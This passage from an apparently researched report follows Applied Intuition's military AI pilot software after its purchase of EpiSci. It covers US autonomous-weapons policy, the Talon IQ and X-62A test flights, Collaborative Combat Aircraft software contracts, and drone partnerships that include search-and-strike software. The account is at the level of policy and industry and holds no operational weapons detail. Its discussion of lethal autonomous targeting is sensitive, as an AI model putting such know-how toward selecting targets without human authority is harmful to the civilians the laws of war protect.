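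According to the same slide, EpiSci led "in all multiagent categories", meaning fights with more than two aircraft. APL ran simulated two-against-one contests after 2020, so EpiSci could have earned that lead there. The X-62A flights could not confirm it because only one AI-flown jet flew at a time.

### Flying an aircraft and authorising a weapon

The X-62A's AI pilots used simulated weapons. Software can manoeuvre a jet without authority to kill. For example, an uncrewed fighter could get behind an enemy aircraft and then wait for a human to approve a missile launch.

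That separation is harder to keep in a close dogfight, where a target may stay in front of the gun for only a second or two. As a compromise, a human would likely choose the target before the fight and let the software decide when to shoot. Under US policy, such an aircraft would be semi-autonomous, because it attacks only targets that a human operator has selected. A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack targets on its own once someone has activated it.

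About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before they come into wide use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). They worry that the weapons will malfunction and that nobody will be accountable for the weapons' actions. They also doubt that software can follow the laws of war, which require commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

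In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) makes a related case from his experience as an Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan. In 2009, he authorised fire on people whom radio intercepts and his own snipers had indicated were the enemy, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have caught the mistake by flagging contradictions, but he wants it to advise the person making the decision, not replace them. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, where far less can confuse them than in a city street. By this reasoning, telling friend from foe is easier in air combat, although a distant radar contact can still be an airliner. It would still be unclear who would be responsible for a wrongful shot.

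Valpiani replied for the Air Force that work like ACE's could "augment" human functions without necessarily replacing them. He left the question of whether AI would replace pilots to the Air Force's planners. As an example of augmentation, he gave software that automatically pulls a fighter away from the ground when its pilot is about to crash. This is a good defence of letting software fly, but it does not address weapons.

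The Pentagon's reply on weapons is Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a weaker promise than it may seem. According to the Congressional Research Service, a person may decide when, where and why to use a weapon without controlling it manually or approving each shot. US officials have also argued that automated targeting could hit military targets more accurately and harm fewer civilians.

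US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, but the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve the systems it covers before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive exempts unarmed platforms, so test flights with simulated weapons appear to fall outside it. Arming the aircraft would bring it under the directive, even with a pilot aboard. The Pentagon would also have to retest a weapon after machine learning changed how it operates, so ACE's practice of revising an agent and flying it again within hours would be difficult to continue with an armed fighter.

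The rules may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no replacement appears to have come out by early December, which leaves the January 2023 version in force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force.

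CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the new directive to treat software that selects targets as a weapon in its own right, whichever aircraft it controls. Under that definition, the rules would cover an AI pilot only if it chose whom to attack as well as manoeuvring. The boundary can be thin in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. Policy is an uncertain safeguard if the Pentagon does not always follow it. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that some Pentagon AI projects did not closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

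## Applied Intuition in military aviation since the purchase

Applied bought EpiSci while the US Air Force was changing how it buys software for combat aircraft. Traditionally, the company that built a fighter also controlled its software, and later changes went through that company. For its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the Air Force buys mission autonomy separately, so a firm that builds no aircraft can compete to supply it. Applied launched a product for this market in May 2025 and flew it on a Northrop Grumman test aircraft in April 2026. But Applied is not among the six companies the Air Force picked in June 2026 to supply CCA software.

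### Software sold separately from the aircraft

One vendor's software can replace another's only if both exchange information with the aircraft in the same way. The Air Force therefore wrote and owns a common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which every CCA software vendor must follow.

Suppose the mission autonomy software selects a radar contact to investigate. It sends the aircraft an instruction, such as a heading, speed and altitude, in a standard format. The flight autonomy software carries out the instruction and sends back the aircraft's position and fuel level. A rival's mission software can use the same format, so the Air Force can switch vendors without rewriting the software that keeps the aircraft flying.

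Aircraft that share a standard can still fly differently, so each new pairing of software and aircraft needs testing. Software designed for a tighter turn than the aircraft can make will perform badly even if every message is in the right format. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes two such pairings. RTX's subsidiary Collins Aerospace tested its software on General Atomics' YFQ-42, and Shield AI tested its own on Anduril's YFQ-44. Those flights showed that the standard works on two aircraft, but not that either company's software works on both.

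The Air Force also changed how it pays. According to the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, it will license the software and pay the full fee only if the software meets the needs of the people using it in combat. It can order licences from any of its six approved vendors over six years. This helps a company like Applied, which has software but no fighter of its own, but it also lets the Air Force switch vendors between orders without changing the aircraft.

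### From TacticalAI to Acuity

Applied launched two families of military products on 20 May 2025, less than four months after the purchase. Acuity is software that runs aboard a vehicle, and Axion is a set of tools for building, testing and commanding it. Applied Intuition's *Axion and Acuity* (2025) credits both to the company's commercial products and "EpiSci's advanced technology", but does not mention TacticalAI.

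The best evidence of a link between TacticalAI and Acuity comes from the X-62A. Applied claims in its launch article that Acuity had already run on the jet in air combat tests. EpiSci was one of several contractors on DARPA's ACE programme, but the Air Force did not list Applied among the industry partners. The dogfights that DARPA and the Air Force have described also took place before the Acuity name existed. Applied Intuition's *Advancing the Digital Mission Space for Air Dominance* (2025) also credits Acuity's design with a quick repair during ACE, when the team noticed its agent performing worse in an engagement, found the cause and had a fix on the aircraft in under 24 hours.

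Applied's Acuity Air Combat Autonomy is probably a renamed version of EpiSci's air combat software, TacticalAI, though this is undocumented and Applied may have rewritten much of the code since.

Applied sells seven Acuity products. Besides air combat software, they include software for groups of drones that search for and strike targets, and software for uncrewed boats. Both match work EpiSci did before the sale. The product for off-road ground vehicles is closer to Applied's own earlier business. Axion includes a tool for "league play", in which agents train against a pool of other agents. APL used a similar method for its best agent in 2020.

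To build an Acuity system, former fighter pilots and other veterans break a mission into tasks, and engineers then assemble a software module for each. Some modules follow hand-written rules, and others are trained with reinforcement learning. On a patrol, for example, rules might set the route and the fuel level at which the aircraft must return, while a learned module chooses the turns that bring it behind an intruder. EpiSci's virtual J-20 used a similar mixture.

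Applied acknowledges weaknesses in both rules and learned behaviour. Rules are predictable and easy to check against military doctrine, but they work poorly in unforeseen situations. Learned behaviour can adapt and may find better tactics, but its reasoning is hard to inspect and it can fail in rare cases. Combining them adds another problem, because two modules that work well alone may still conflict. For example, the patrol rules might send the aircraft home just as the learned module commits it to an attack. Applied accepts that testing the parts separately is not enough, and its remedy is to test the whole system in simulation and then in flight.

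Less is known about what happened to EpiSci's staff, beyond the departures of Javorsek, Cotting and Dube. EpiSci's name is still on its Air Force contract for a modular autonomy kit. HigherGov lists the contract as running for two years, to December 2026. The kit's description resembles Acuity's, and the contract may have helped pay for Acuity's development, but Applied has not publicly connected the two.

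### The Talon IQ flight

In Acuity's most fully reported flight since the purchase, on 15 April 2026, the software flew a Model 437 jet over Mojave, California. Northrop's subsidiary Scaled Composites built the jet, and Northrop converted it so that software could fly it. The flight was part of Talon IQ, a Northrop test programme in which other companies can try their software. Applied was in the first group of partners in September 2025, when the programme was called Beacon, according to Janes (2025). Merlin, which had tried to buy EpiSci the year before, was also in that group.

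The flight lasted three hours and was the eighth of the programme. The test pilot climbed to altitude and handed control to Prism, Northrop's mission autonomy software. Prism ran the overall mission but could use another company's software for a single task, which Northrop calls a skill. The skill in this test was a combat air patrol, in which an aircraft guards an area, ready to intercept intruders.

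Applied's engineers had installed Acuity inside Prism. When Prism gave it the task, Acuity decided how the aircraft should fly the patrol, and the system translated those decisions into commands for the flight autonomy. Control then passed in mid-air to software from Accelint, another defence software company, and eventually returned to Prism. Applied Intuition (2026) and Northrop's press release, carried by EDR Magazine as *Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ swaps autonomy skills in flight with Applied Intuition* (2026), both put Acuity first. *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap* (McDonald, 2026) reports the opposite order, based on a briefing by Northrop's Dan Salluce on the day of the flight.

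Shield AI's Hivemind had flown on the same aircraft a few weeks earlier with more authority. Breaking Defense's *Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ testbed hot-swaps AI brains mid-flight* (2026) reports that in March Prism gave Hivemind full control of the aircraft. Hivemind flew a patrol and simulated attacks on targets before returning control to Prism. Applied presented its own test as a more advanced kind of integration because Acuity ran inside Prism rather than replacing it. That is a fair point about the software engineering, but Acuity had the narrower job, since Prism controlled when it was used and for what.

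The April test flight is good evidence that Applied can fit its software into another company's system and fly it, but it shows little about combat. None of the published accounts mentions an opponent or a simulated weapon, and a patrol that meets no intruder is mostly navigation. The companies did not publish any measure of how well Acuity or Accelint's software flew the patrol, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

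The swap was also planned, with each company's software queued up in advance. A harder test would be a failure in the middle of a fight, where Prism would have to detect that Acuity had frozen or chosen a dangerous heading and take over within seconds. Salluce described mission autonomy as choosing where to go, how fast, in what direction and at what altitude, so the flight did not test the close dogfighting for which EpiSci was best known.

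A pilot stayed aboard as a backup, though Scaled Composites described the job as "mostly hands-off". As on the X-62A, having a pilot aboard sped up testing. New software could fly after about a day of ground tests, without the long approval process for an uncrewed aircraft.

### Fighting beyond visual range

DARPA's successor to the ACE dogfights is Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), a programme for teams of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. The agents in the 2020 contest had perfect information, but an aircraft at long range may have only a faint radar contact that could be one aircraft, two aircraft or a decoy, and its teammates may see something different. DARPA's *AIR* sets out two lines of work for developers: building fast simulation models that account for this uncertainty and improve as they receive more data, and writing software that lets several aircraft choose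 and carry out tactics together in real time.

EpiSci and PhysicsAI's 18-month AIR contract began in June 2024, so it should have ended around December 2025. It was worth $6 million, more than three others from the programme's first phase. Lockheed Martin (2024) received $4.6 million and BAE Systems (2024) received $4 million. Systems & Technology Research, a Massachusetts company, started with $5.9 million, but in August 2025 DARPA added $11.4 million and extended its contract to February 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001124C0309*.

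There is no known comparable extension for EpiSci or Applied. This is a reason to doubt that Applied still takes part, but it doesn't prove that Applied has left, because the Pentagon's daily contract notices cover only larger awards and Applied could be working as a subcontractor to PhysicsAI or another firm.

AIR's agents have meanwhile begun to fly more ordinary fighters. Under a joint programme called VENOM, the Air Force and DARPA fitted a group of standard F-16s with a kit that connects software to the flight controls and sensors. The pilot can switch between human and AI control. On 16 July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying one of these jets at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with a pilot aboard to monitor it.

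DARPA did not name the agent's developer. EpiSci's AIR contract makes the company a possible source, but any other developer in the programme or a government laboratory could also have built the agent, so the flights can't be credited to Applied on this evidence. DARPA also did not report a fight. It presented the flights mainly as progress on the test equipment, with later flights to involve several agents and formations of aircraft.

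Lockheed Martin has published much more about its own agent. By April 2026, the X-62A had made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights in a test series, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The Air Force announced the results on 4 August. The agent used live data from an infrared pod, which finds aircraft by their heat, and locked on to the target by itself. In the 2024 tests, according to an Air Force spokesman, human operators had locked on while the AI flew.

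These flights addressed the main gap in the ACE dogfights, the lack of live sensors. But the target was a T-38, a training jet, and it is unclear how hard its pilot tried to escape. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) also gives the number of intercepts but not the number of failed attempts. Even so, Lockheed has reported a named agent intercepting a live target using a real sensor, and Applied has published nothing similar for Acuity since the purchase.

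The Test Pilot School also flew an agent from another company in a separate X-62A project on safety rules. The Air Force identified the supplier only as a "non-prime contractor", meaning it is not one of the large firms that usually lead weapons programmes. Applied and several of its competitors fit that description.

### The competition for CCA software

CCA is the largest opportunity in the United States for the kind of software Applied bought with EpiSci. The Air Force wants more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. For fiscal 2027, it asked for roughly $1.4 billion to develop them and nearly $1 billion to buy them, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026). The software's share of that money is not public.

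On 17 June 2026 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first version, Increment 1. It put six companies in the pool for mission autonomy: Anduril, Collins, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won production options, which pay for six months of further development. The Air Force will then keep one or two of those three for another six months, and plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. The other companies remain as backups.

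Neither Applied nor the Air Force appears to have disclosed whether Applied bid, so its absence does not show that it bid and lost. The Air Force had kept most of the earlier competition secret. In July 2024 it revealed that five companies were working on CCA mission software but declined to name them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. Applied did not yet own EpiSci at that time. Aviation Week's *USAF awards CCA production contracts Anduril General Atomics* lists only the six pool members as candidates for the production options. Applied was therefore probably not a candidate for one, but it might still have sought a place in the pool.

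Anduril's experience suggests that a company can recover from an early loss. In September 2025 a source told Breaking Defense that Anduril had been knocked out of the software competition. Nine months later, after finding basic problems in its approach and rebuilding its software, it held one of the three production options. But Anduril was also building one of the two aircraft, which gave it a continuing role in CCA that Applied lacks.

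Applied's most plausible way in is through Northrop. The Air Force can order licences from Northrop at any time in the next six years, and Applied has shown that Acuity can run inside Northrop's Prism. If the Air Force bought Prism, Northrop could include Acuity as one of its skills and pay Applied as a subcontractor. But no public agreement commits Northrop to do so. Northrop lacks a production option, and it has its own patrol software and other partners to choose from.

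The next version of CCA, Increment 2, may offer a better chance. *With an Eye To CCA Increment 2, Talon IQ Conducts Test Flight* (Wolfe, 2026) connects Northrop's test programme with Increment 2, which the Air Force is running as a separate competition. Nine companies have early development contracts for it. Up to six designs could go forward, and the current concept phase could end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force's next robot-wingman*). The Air Force has released few details, so it is too early to know how much room it will leave for software companies outside the current pool.

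### Partnerships with aircraft and drone makers

Applied has also signed agreements with companies that already sell equipment to armed forces. The least developed is a July 2026 memorandum of understanding with Callen-Lenz, a British drone maker, to explore how Applied's software could help several drones work together. *Callen-Lenz and Applied Intuition UK collaborate to advance AI-enhanced autonomous capabilities* (2026), an announcement carried by sUAS News, quotes Applied's UK head as looking forward to "fielding this integration" for deep strikes. But the memorandum only records an intention to collaborate, and the companies did not report a test or a delivery.

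The partnership with SNC, an American aerospace and defence company, is aimed at a more definite product, but that product is a ground vehicle. AAP's *SNC and Applied Intuition Forge Alliance to Fast-track Battlefield Autonomy* (2025), a company press release from December, describes a plan to put SNC's air-defence equipment on vehicles that drive themselves off-road. The system would use Acuity's ground-vehicle software, so it draws more on Applied's original business than on EpiSci's AI pilots. The companies would also "explore" uses in other kinds of equipment. The release did not report a finished system or a customer.

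Applied has gone furthest with AeroVironment, an American drone maker. Under an agreement announced on 29 July 2026, Acuity's search-and-strike software will go into Mayhem 10, a small drone that can carry a 10-pound payload, such as a camera, a jammer or a warhead, more than 100 kilometres. AeroVironment's *AV and Applied Intuition Establish Strategic Collaboration to Advance Uncrewed Teaming* (2026) reports that the companies had already demonstrated several of the drones coordinating and adapting to different threats. They had not yet tested these functions in April, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AV, Applied Intuition Team to Bring Collaborative Autonomy to Mayhem 10*.

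AeroVironment expected to begin producing Mayhem 10 in small numbers in 2026 and is offering it for the US Army's Launched Effects programme, which is buying such small drones. Applied has also held a demonstration for the Army with another drone maker, AEVEX Aerospace. Neither AeroVironment nor Applied announced an Army order for Mayhem 10 with Acuity aboard. They also did not say how much the drones would decide for themselves. One operator would supervise a team of drones that can find and attack targets "autonomously". Under the Pentagon's policy, the weapon's category would depend on whether that operator selects the targets.
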